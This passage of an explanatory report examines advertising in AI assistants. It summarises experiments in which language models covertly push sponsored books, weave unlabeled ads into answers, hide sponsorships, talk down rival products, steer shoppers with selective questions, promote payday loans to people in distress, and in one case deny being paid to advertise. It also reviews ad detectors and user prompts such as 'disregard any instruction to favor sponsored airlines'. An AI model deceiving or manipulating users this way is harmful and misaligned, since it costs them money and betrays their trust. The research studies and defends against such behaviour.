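| Google's AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the generated summary |
| Google's Gemini app | No documented ads; in January Google said it had no current plans for them |
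| Microsoft's Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a sentence connecting them to the conversation |
| Perplexity | Sells products through the assistant, but states that advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Anthropic's Claude | No ads, and a pledge to keep it that way |

Google treats AI Overviews and Gemini differently. AI Overviews are part of a search page where people have seen ads for decades, and advertisers can place ads there through existing campaigns. Gemini is closer to ChatGPT, and Google has less search revenue to protect there. Ads within a summary are harder to separate from the answer than ads below it.

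Copilot also weakens the separation, even though its ads come after the answer. According to Adblock Plus, it writes a sentence related to the user's prompt above the sponsored content. Copilot therefore writes part of the sales pitch, whereas in ChatGPT's standard format the advertiser supplies the text.

Anthropic has pledged not to show sponsored links beside conversations, let advertisers influence answers or include product placements that users didn't ask for. The pledge is also a selling point. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised during the 2026 Super Bowl, and Forrester cites a social media analysis in which Anthropic's commercials got a warmer response than OpenAI's. A sponsored link in Claude would visibly break the pledge. Hidden influence on answers would be as hard to detect as in ChatGPT, but Anthropic has no advertisers to please as long as it sells no advertising. Like OpenAI,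 it could change its policy if subscriptions and business customers stopped covering the cost of free users.

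## The bookshop experiment: can users tell when an assistant is selling?

A provider that secretly let sponsors influence its assistant's answers would run little risk if users couldn't tell. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether they can. In January and February 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each chose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterward. The researchers' software randomly designated one in five of the books they saw as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would pick one about 20% of the time.

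Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models. Three were American (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2). Each time the assistant searched the catalog, it showed five books in a swipeable row, one of them sponsored.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Share choosing a sponsored book |
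|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top of each page of results | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement only | Put them first in the row, with the catalog's own descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, persuasion | Had the model push them strongly in its descriptions | 61.2% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | Did the same, but warned people and marked the books "Sponsored" | 55.5% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | Had the model push them without raising suspicion | 40.7% |

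Switching from search to chat alone made a difference of only 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34 points, so it changed what about a third of people chose. Every model sold well, at rates from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5, though with about 80 people per model, these differences could also be due to chance.

ChatGPT's standard ads resemble placement more than persuasion, because they sit below the answer and the advertiser writes them. The 61% therefore doesn't measure how those ads affect people's choices, but it suggests what a company could gain by moving the sales pitch into the answer. At a commission of $1 per sponsored book, 100 shoppers would bring in about $27 with placement and $61 with persuasion.

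### How the models sold

The researchers classified the tactics in the models' descriptions. In the persuasion version, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, nearly always praised it in superlatives or emotional language, and often told people that it suited their tastes. They were much more likely to give the other books a caveat or warning (by 55 percentage points) or a flat description that gave no reason to read them (by 42 points). The models rarely made outright false claims in a book's favor.

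Sponsored books sold best in conversations where the model had talked down or neglected the alternatives. Superlatives had no clear link with sales, perhaps because the models used them for almost every sponsored book. These are only correlations, since the models chose their tactics to fit the conversation, but they suggest why this kind of selling is hard to spot. A remark that a novel starts slowly may be fair. The bias lies in making such remarks about four books and not the fifth, and a reader who knows none of the books can't tell which ones deserved the criticism.

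Models that had to hide their intent treated the books more equally, so they sold less. A provider that wanted to avoid discovery would have to give up some income, but in this experiment it would still have sold far more sponsored books than placement did.

### Who noticed

After choosing a book, participants answered whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favored. Each person's detection score is the share of those books that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. In the persuasion version, 22.3% noticed bias and 80.1% of their identifications were right, which gives:

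0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9%

| Version | Noticed bias | Identifications that were right | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

In some rows the first two figures don't multiply exactly to the third, because the researchers averaged each one over the five models.

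About 11% of people reported bias even when the system only placed sponsored books first, and most of the books they named were wrong. If about 11% would suspect any shopping tool, open persuasion made only about 12 more people in every 100 suspicious. Concealed persuasion made about four more suspicious, a difference that could be due to chance.

People who noticed persuasion usually knew which book the assistant was pushing, so most of the failure came from not suspecting anything. Two questions were enough in the chocolate experiment, but a reminder to look for bias might not be enough here, because the people who noticed persuasion may just have met the clumsiest sales pitches.

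The labeled version's score of 35.1% probably understates how many participants knew which books were sponsored, because the survey had no question about this. Six in ten of these participants said they had noticed no bias, although they had received a warning and the sponsored books carried labels. Few can have missed both, so many probably saw the labels but didn't think of an openly sponsored book as "bias".

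Participants also had less reason and less opportunity to check than real shoppers do. The researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, and a poor choice cost them no money. They earned a flat $2 for about 11 minutes, so finishing faster raised their hourly pay. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of them used AI assistants at least a few times a week.

The assistant's price was the same in every version, so the experiment measures how weak people's scrutiny is but can't show whether a price of zero weakened it. Paying might not help much, because a subscriber who read the same five descriptions would have just as much trouble telling which caveats were fair.

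### Did persuasion leave people worse off?

The researchers next asked each participant to choose between keeping the book and taking $1. They then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again.

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning the truth | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat, placement only | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
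| Chat, persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

The differences in the first column could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuaded participants were really convinced, because people pushed into a book they didn't want would have taken the dollar more often. The ratings support this argument, since persuaded participants were about as confident as the others that their book would suit them.

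But more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40. Most of them evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked, and people who don't mind which option they get are easier to steer. The 61% may therefore be a poor guide to how people would choose a car or a surgeon.

The five-point fall is also larger than it sounds, because few people had kept the book in the first place. In the persuasion version, about 152 people kept it at first, and 26 of them (17%) took the dollar once they knew the truth. In the search version, 10 of about 133 did (8%). Some of the 152 had picked an unsponsored book and had little reason to change their minds, so the rate among people with a sponsored book was probably higher than 17%.

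Most people stood by their choice, and for a single novel the assistant's selling probably doesn't matter much. The sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to the person's request, and it came from a list of readers' favorites. Someone who ends up with their third choice of thriller may enjoy it just as much.

Satisfaction is a poor test of harm, though, because people can't miss an alternative they never seriously considered. Suppose an assistant steers someone to a $120 vacuum cleaner when an $80 one is just as good. The buyer may be happy with it for years and still be $40 worse off. The experiment couldn't produce this kind of loss, since the books were free to participants and the sponsors were random. Real sponsors choose to pay, and companies that make more profit on each sale can afford to pay more. Persuasion would then tend to push people toward high-margin products,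 and the harm would grow with the price. Other sellers would also lose customers when the assistant raised undeserved caveats about their products.

### Labels and warnings

Labels and a warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The labels and warning may have helped somewhat, but they did not come close to removing the effect of persuasion. This comparison is also slightly weaker than the others because the researchers ran the labeled version about two weeks after the unlabeled one.

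One likely reason is that readers can use a label to discount the praise for one book, but can't tell from it that the assistant has also talked down the other four. The models used nearly the same tactics with labels as without them. After hearing the full explanation, participants who had seen the labels were just as likely as the others to give up their book, so they seem to have learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the labels.

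A fuller disclosure worked better in an experiment on politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The conversation moved people's views 12.6 points toward the policy on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label did not reduce the shift (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their views moved only 6.3 points.

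Halving the effect of persuasion in the bookshop would have meant a fall of about 17 points, slightly more than is consistent with the data there. The difference may come from the subject, since people defend their political views more than their taste in novels. It may also come from the warning, which told bookshop participants that the chatbot would promote some products but didn't show them the instruction to make those products look much more attractive than the rest. A shopping experiment could test whether quoting that instruction works better.

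Knowing about a chatbot's bias isn't always enough to resist it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dispute with a model that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning with a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The political card may have worked because people who read it knew exactly which conclusion to resist. Someone warned only about flattery still has to work out which parts of the chatbot's advice are flattery.

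### Ads woven into everyday answers

People in the bookshop knew they were shopping, but *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied ads in conversations about other things. The researchers built a chatbot that worked products into its replies, and they told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants asked it for things like a meal plan, a story or a cover letter. Some had a version without ads, some had unlabeled ads, and some had ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the corner of the reply. Each version ran on GPT-4o for some participants and the older GPT-3.5 for others, which made six groups of about 30 people.

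*GenAI Advertising* (2024), the first version of the paper, reports that between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot had mentioned the learning sites Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for sources. People who got unlabeled ads from GPT-4o rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who got no ads from the same model, though the comparison is uncertain because the groups were small.

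About half of the participants who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and no more than four clicked it. About 18 participants instead asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to remove them. That seems natural in a conversation, but it only works if the chatbot answers honestly. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no.

The ads could also end up in the user's own work. One person asked for a cover letter and got one in which the applicant praised the design tool Canva. If they had sent it unread, the ad would have reached an employer who had never used the chatbot. This is a bigger risk with agents, which write and send things on a user's behalf.

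The chatbot put an ad into every reply where the product was even remotely relevant, an average of nearly eight per conversation. A company that advertised less often would annoy people less, but its ads might be harder to notice. The models are also old, and GPT-4o was already better than GPT-3.5 at making people feel positive about the products.

### Software that looks for ads

If people can't spot these ads, software might do it for them, as ad blockers do on websites. An ad blocker can recognize the address an ad comes from, but an ad inside an answer is part of the text. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on answers from AI search services. Language models had inserted ads into about a third of the answers.

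The researchers then acted as advertisers trying to avoid detection. They had the original models and newer ones rewrite the ads in four styles, from openly emotional promotion to a subtle mention backed by factual reasons.

| Detector | Ads found in the original style | Ads found in its hardest test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, which judges each word in the context of the whole answer | 99.8% | 98.8% |
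| MiniLM, a smaller language model | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, which looks only at which words a sentence contains | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector got only slightly worse, but the simple ones that would run most easily on a phone failed badly. They also raise more false alarms than is apparent from the table. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 answers contain an ad. At the error rates from the hardest tests, the random forest would find 13 of the ads and wrongly flag about 52 clean answers, so four out of five warnings would be false. ModernBERT would find nearly all 30 and wrongly flag about two. Removing an ad is harder than detecting it, because the software has to find exactly where the ad begins and ends. In the subtlest ads, ModernBERT marked the exact boundaries of only about 70% of the parts, such as the product's name.

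Even ModernBERT's results may not carry over to the kind of selling in the bookshop. Heineking and colleagues tested ads that a model had added to a finished answer, which may leave a noticeable break in the text. The bookshop assistants wrote their answers to favor sponsors from the start, and they sold partly by neglecting the other books, which leaves no ad text to detect. A recommendation is an ad because someone paid for it, so a detector that recognizes sales language still can't distinguish a paid recommendation from an identical unpaid one.

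Users might get better recommendations by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table has the same columns for every product, which may leave less room to praise one and neglect the rest. But users have to think of asking for one, and a provider could also instruct its assistant to favor sponsors in tables.

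Providers could also make detection unnecessary. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which the model writes its answer without ads, and an auction then places finished ads between the paragraphs. The provider can check these ads in advance and label them. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they don't need to see what the user wrote. People would probably still need convincing, since only 2 of 48 participants in the researchers' own small survey found ads in AI answers acceptable, and 31 found them unacceptable.

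This design would rule out the tactics that worked in the bookshop experiment, provided the model writes its answer without regard to who is paying. Users couldn't check that from what they see on the screen, just as they can't check OpenAI's promise of independent answers.

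## The flight-booking tests: whose interest do models serve?

The bookshop assistants pushed sponsored books because the researchers had ordered them to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families with a milder instruction that left them free to put the user first. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website. The website is the operator, the company that builds a product on a model and writes its standing instructions, which users normally don't see.

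In one version of the instructions, the researchers asked the model to "prioritize displaying flights" from three sponsoring airlines. In others, they told it to guide customers toward these airlines, or that company guidelines recommended favoring them. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $699. The sponsored flight therefore usually cost more than twice as much, though the researchers call it almost twice as expensive. They picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results.

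### Seven conflicts of interest

Recommending the more expensive of two similar products is only one way to favor a sponsor. To find others, the researchers started from four norms that the philosopher Paul Grice said people expect each other to follow in a cooperative conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), stay relevant (relevance), and be brief and clear (manner). An assistant that breaks these norms can easily mislead a user who assumes it follows them.

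| Situation | What favors the company | Norms it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommending the sponsored one | Relevance |
| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsor's product instead | Relevance, quantity |
| The user wants information about both products | Lying about the sponsored one or overpraising it | Quality, manner |
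| The user might hesitate over a sponsored product | Not saying that it is sponsored | Quantity, manner |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Leaving the flaw out | Quantity, manner |
| The assistant can do the task itself | Sending the user to a sponsor's service | Manner |
| A sponsor's service would probably harm the user | Recommending it anyway | Relevance |

Some of this conduct may also be illegal. Wu and colleagues cite a 2020 FTC complaint against LendEDU, a website whose rankings looked objective but depended on payment.

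### Which flight the models suggested

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

A traveler who follows such a recommendation loses far more than the website gains. At the middle of each price range, the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600, so the traveler pays $750 more. With a 10% commission, the site earns $135. The traveler would be better off paying the site $135 directly and taking the cheaper flight.

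Models recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Letting models reason before they answered raised the rate for richer customers by 17.5 points on average. The rate for poorer customers fell by 9 points, though this could be due to chance.

Wealth may not be the only cause of this gap. The richer customers, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, wanted to see friends or go to a concert. The poorer ones worked in warehouses or fast food, and most were traveling because of an emergency. A model that was more careful with people in trouble would produce the same gap. A surgeon can spare $750 more easily than a warehouse worker, but gets nothing extra for spending it. If assistants do treat richer people worse, customers may learn to pretend to be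 poor.

### Weighing the user against the company

To separate the effect of wealth from other details, the researchers told the models how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the site earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × user's benefit + γ × company's benefit

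user's benefit = (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ user's wealth

company's benefit = commission rate × sponsored price

The log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio: the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. The user's benefit is negative because the sponsored flight costs more. An extra $750 gives a benefit of −0.15 for someone with $5,000 and about −0.004 for someone with $200,000. The researchers divided each benefit by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, so that β and γ are on the same scale. A higher β means the model responds more to the user's loss, and a higher γ means it responds more to the commission.

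For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the paper gives α = 0.33, β = 0.81 and γ = 0.35. The published values of α appear to be probabilities, so this model recommends the sponsored flight 33% of the time (log-odds of −0.71) when both benefits are average. If the user's loss shrinks by one standard deviation, the log-odds rise by 0.81 to 0.10, or about 53%. If the commission rises by one standard deviation instead, the log-odds rise by 0.35 to −0.36, or about 41%.

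Most models likewise responded more to the customer's money than to the commission. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had a β of 2.57 and a γ of only 0.01. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that ignores the size of the commission may still recommend a flight that costs the traveler an extra $750 to earn the site a 1% commission of $13.50.

Models also sometimes recommended flights that customers couldn't afford. When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When customers couldn't afford either flight, the rate was 31.5%.

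### When the customer had already chosen

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much, so it was unlikely to be a helpful alternative.

The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stops. But when Grok mentioned the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favorably than the customer's choice at least 93% of the time. Honest descriptions would have favored the sponsored flight at most half the time, since the sponsors were chosen at random.

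On average, the models failed to say the flight was sponsored in 65% of the replies that mentioned it, and left out its price in 21%. The effect of not disclosing the sponsorship varies. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed it, but always gave the price and rarely praised the flight, so a customer could easily turn the flight down.

### Homework help and payday loans

The third experiment gave a general assistant a narrower instruction, to promote sponsors when the model believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit". Some users asked for help with a math problem, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model tried to solve the problem, but many also recommended a study service that the user no longer needed.

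Other users were short of money for rent, a car repair or a brother's insulin. The sponsors were two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Every model except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Promoted a study service | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
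| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | Over 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

A model's result in one test is a poor predictor of its result in another. GPT-5.1 never promoted an unnecessary study service but often promoted a harmful loan. Claude did best on flights and loans and worst on disclosure. To show that its assistant is safe to use with advertising, a company would therefore have to test several kinds of conflict.

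### One sentence from the user

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer customers.

The pattern for wealth and commission also held. With a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers who had $500 and 93% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed these rates by no more than 5 percentage points. The paper also presents its α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 as a close match to the original 0.86, but the first figure seems to be a log-odds and the second a probability. A log-odds of 0.81 is a probability of 69%, which is 17 points below 86%.

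Researchers usually have another model score the replies, and the rates depend heavily on how the scoring is done. On the same replies from the open-weight models, three scoring models produced rates of 47%, 65% and 71% for sponsored recommendations, and 5%, 33% and 34% for failing to disclose the sponsorship. An early run produced a rate of 4.7% because one scoring model reached its word limit before giving a verdict. Differences of a few percentage points between models in these tests therefore mean little.

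The paper's main addition was to have the customer push back. The researchers added one of four requests, each no longer than thirty tokens, to the customer's message.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
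| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

These results hardly depended on which model did the scoring. But despite the paper's title, the most successful request didn't just ask for a table; it also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a table alone would help someone choosing a vacuum cleaner who cares about more than price.

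### Who would think to ask?

The paper recommends teaching people to make such requests, which would cost much less than retraining every assistant. But users have to suspect a problem before they try to fix it, and in the bookshop fewer than a quarter noticed that the assistant was selling. People who ask for the cheapest acceptable flight have also already decided what matters to them. Those who ask an open question because they don't know how to choose need the most protection and are the least likely to make such a request.

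Software could add the sentence automatically, for example through a browser extension. Operators could still block it with instructions of their own.

The paper makes an exception for harmful products such as payday loans, arguing that neither education nor price-comparison sites would help because someone who needs money at once can't shop around. All 200 replies from the OpenAI models promoted payday lending to people in financial distress, as did 958 of 1,000 from the open-weight models. The argument is plausible, but the researchers tried their four requests only on flights, and a user who asked for the cheapest way to cover the rent might get better advice.

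The loan figures may also be too high. The researchers counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if it warned against payday loans. They checked 30 replies and estimated that such errors inflated the count by less than 2%. A sample of 30 is too small to support that estimate, because even if it contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 10%.

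### Bias without an order to sell

The operator asked for favoritism in the flight tests, but other experiments tested whether models would show it without being asked. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) had eight models advise an invented company on whether to cut investment. The company's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the trials, income was on course to fall $30,000 short, and in most of these, cutting the investment would close the gap. The instructions told every model to be objective but varied whom it reported to.

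When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the investment budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to an outside auditor. That difference could be due to chance, but a follow-up with four of the models found a clearer one. The extra cut was 12.2% when the bonus would go to the model's own supervisor and 4.2% when it would go to another executive. Three of the eight models in the main experiment showed no sign of favoring the chief executive. Working for someone therefore seems to bias some models slightly, but much less than an instruction to favor sponsors does.

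Models may also favor the company that made them. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when coding agents could choose which company's AI software kit to use, Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time and OpenAI's Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's. When told in the prompt that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't. These preferences may simply come from seeing more examples of the maker's tools in training, rather than from loyalty.

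*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) studied commissions on travel packages. Simulated travelers accepted packages 7.7 percentage points more often after reading messages from a small model told it was selling for commission than after reading a plain factual description. Part of that effect may come from sales language in general rather than from the commission. Liu also chose cases in which the traveler was close to undecided, so the effect on ordinary bookings is probably smaller.

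### Steering through the question

An assistant can also favor a sponsor through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is much more comfortable, the other pair is much better on a second feature, and their battery life is the same. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares most about the second feature may truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends the sponsored pair. The recommendation fits the answer, but the question left out the other pair's main advantage.

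Li tested this with GPT-6 Sol, a model that OpenAI provides to ChatGPT subscribers. One copy of the model asked a simulated shopper a question, and a separate copy that had no information about the sponsor made the recommendation.

| Instruction to the model asking the question | Sponsored product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful tradeoff | 40% |
| The platform benefits from this product, but stay helpful | 40% |
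| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's | 70% |

The last instruction left the shopper worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none. An auditor who examined only the final recommendation would probably miss this. Another model checked 20 of these recommendations and rated all of them consistent with the shopper's answers.

The experiment in the middle row comes closest to testing a mild incentive on a current model, and it found no effect. But it was small, and a model that asks a fair question might still recommend an overpriced flight. All of the models that Wu and colleagues tested have been superseded, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the flight tests on current ones. Newer models may not do better, because in the original study, larger and newer models treated users better in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek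 and Llama families.

### Obedience or failure?

If a current model recommended the $1,350 flight because the website had asked it to, whether that was a failure would depend on whom the model is supposed to serve. Developers often describe alignment as making a model do what people want, but that description doesn't specify whose wishes the model should follow when the operator and the user want different things.

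View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* defends the models, arguing that the study shows only that they follow instructions, which is good for safety. A model that overrode its instructions in favor of its own judgment would be hard to predict or control. A booking site is also a shop, and people expect shop assistants to promote what their employer wants to sell. When something goes wrong, there is a company to hold responsible, as when Air Canada had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot had made up.

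The case for putting the user first starts with the fact that a traveler who asks for advice gets what looks like advice and can't see the instruction behind it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, as US investment advisers owe their clients. According to the paper, a developer breaches this duty by letting its own interests influence decisions that affect the user, even if the user isn't harmed. The paper is mainly about engagement, but the same reasoning would cover a sponsored flight that the traveler ended up enjoying. Genasci Smith, Wu and King point out in a Stanford brief on agents and conflicts of interest that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses what to do. This makes the duty more important for agents than for chatbots.

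Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* describes a report by Sally Hubbard that says policymakers could either require agents to work for their users or make sure users understand when an agent works for a company. The second option would remove much of the conflict between operator and user. An assistant can show the sponsored flight first, label it as sponsored, and give its price alongside that of the unsponsored flight. This satisfies a request to prioritize sponsors and still lets the traveler choose.

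Obedience therefore explains some results better than others. In the first experiment, some prompts told the model to name a flight and add nothing else, so it couldn't disclose anything. Recommending the sponsored flight there was a defensible reading of its instructions. But no operator in these tests asked a model to hide a sponsorship, and the models usually did so anyway. The operator in the loan test wanted sponsors promoted only when the user would benefit. And when the booking site added that the assistant should act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini went against both the customer's interests and the site's instruction. In most cases they recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, and in many cases over 90% of the time.

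If an operator did order a model to conceal a sponsorship, the model could openly refuse. Safety researchers worry most about models that secretly work against the people in charge of them, but an open refusal leaves the operator in control, free to change the instruction or use a different model.

A booking site usually gets its model from another company, which can forbid its customers to use the model against users' interests. ChatGPT and other free assistants lack this check, because the developer is also the operator and has its own reasons to sell. There is no public evidence that any major provider gives its assistant instructions like those in the flight tests. The official documents that Qiu and Mei collected describe labeled ads outside the answer, and none mentions payment for what the answer recommends. But the tests suggest that a provider could change what its assistant recommends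 by adding a sentence or two of instructions, without retraining the model. Publishing the assistant's instructions would let outsiders check for such a sentence, though not for a preference that the model had learned in training.

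## Free agents that act: an ad-supported coding agent and paid items in agent tools

Amp, a coding agent, tested whether ads can pay for tasks that cost far more than a chat answer. It began showing ads in October 2025 and stopped less than six months later.

### Amp Free

A coding agent reads a programmer's files, writes and changes code, and runs it to see whether it works. The software company Sourcegraph launched Amp Free, a free version of its agent with ads from 13 companies that sell tools to programmers. Amp (2025) described this as a bet that millions of developers would prefer ads to paying $20 to $200 or more a month. Sourcegraph matched the ads to the code the user was working on, and promised to show them separately from the agent's responses and never let them influence those responses.

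Amp kept costs down by buying spare computing capacity at a discount. Free users got a mix of open models, restricted versions of leading models, and models still in testing. Some model providers asked Amp to hide which model it was using, so users couldn't always find out which model had written the code when judging how far to trust it.

At first, users also had to agree that Amp and its model providers could keep their code and train on it. In ben.page's *My coding agent has ads now*, a developer who liked Amp called this a "complete non-starter" for work. One week after the launch, Amp dropped the condition and switched off training for everyone who had accepted it. Amp introduced the change with "We heard you!" and explained that advertising had made the training data unnecessary.

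So users sometimes object to the terms of a free service. But programmers have an unusually strong reason to read those terms, because code written at work usually belongs to an employer who may forbid sharing it. Amp also had a commercial reason to concede, since its advertisers sell largely to companies, and people who could use Amp Free only for hobby projects were probably less valuable to advertisers.

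Unlike ordinary ads, these appeared in an agent that could act on them. If an ad suggested adding a login system, the user could tell Amp to install the advertiser's product in their program. The developer at ben.page admired this because it removed the effort of trying something new. But in making that effort, a programmer would normally read about the product's price and compare the product with others. Someone who skips this may end up with a supplier they never really chose, and removing the product later takes work.

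### Why ads paid for too little

Advertisers were interested. The Information reported in November 2025 that Amp's ad-supported model seemed to be working, and Amp later put its ad sales at an annual rate of more than $10 million, or about $2.5 million a quarter. For comparison, EthicalAds (2026), an ad network for developers, earned its publishers $161,800 in the first quarter of 2026.

Over the winter, Amp made the free offer much more generous. In *The Frontier Is Now Free*, it announced credits worth $10 a day, or about $300 a month, for the full agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Users could turn off the ads if they gave up the credits. Amp closed the offer to new users on February 10, 2026, writing that it needed to slow its growth and spend less time supporting new users and preventing fraud and abuse. Fraud was predictable, since an allowance of that size is close to paying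 people to join.

Amp removed the ads on March 30, according to the dates in Releasebot's *Ampcode Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Most people who had the free allowance kept it for the time being. Amp explained that "ads just don't pay for enough frontier tokens to make a difference". Frontier tokens are output from the most capable models.

This table shows how many ads one person would have to see to cover $10 of computing. Amp hasn't published what it charged for an ad, so the ad prices are assumptions.

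| Assumed price per 1,000 views | Views needed per day | Over an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2,000 | One every 14 seconds |
| $20 | 500 | About one a minute |
| $100 | 100 | About one every five minutes |

If advertisers paid $4 a click instead, each user would have to click five ads every two days, which few people would keep doing for long.

The reported ad sales lead to the same conclusion without any assumption about prices. Ten million dollars a year would pay for about 2,700 people who used the full $10 every day, or 27,000 who used $1 a day. Amp may have paid less than list price for its computing, in which case the same money would have covered more people.

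At $20 per thousand views, each view earns 2 cents. That would pay for 20 fast chat answers at the invented cost of 0.1 cents each used earlier. Amp's *Pricing* gives the example of a coding conversation that uses $2.50 of computing, which would take 125 views to pay for. If the user watched the agent work for ten minutes, they would have to see a new ad about every five seconds.

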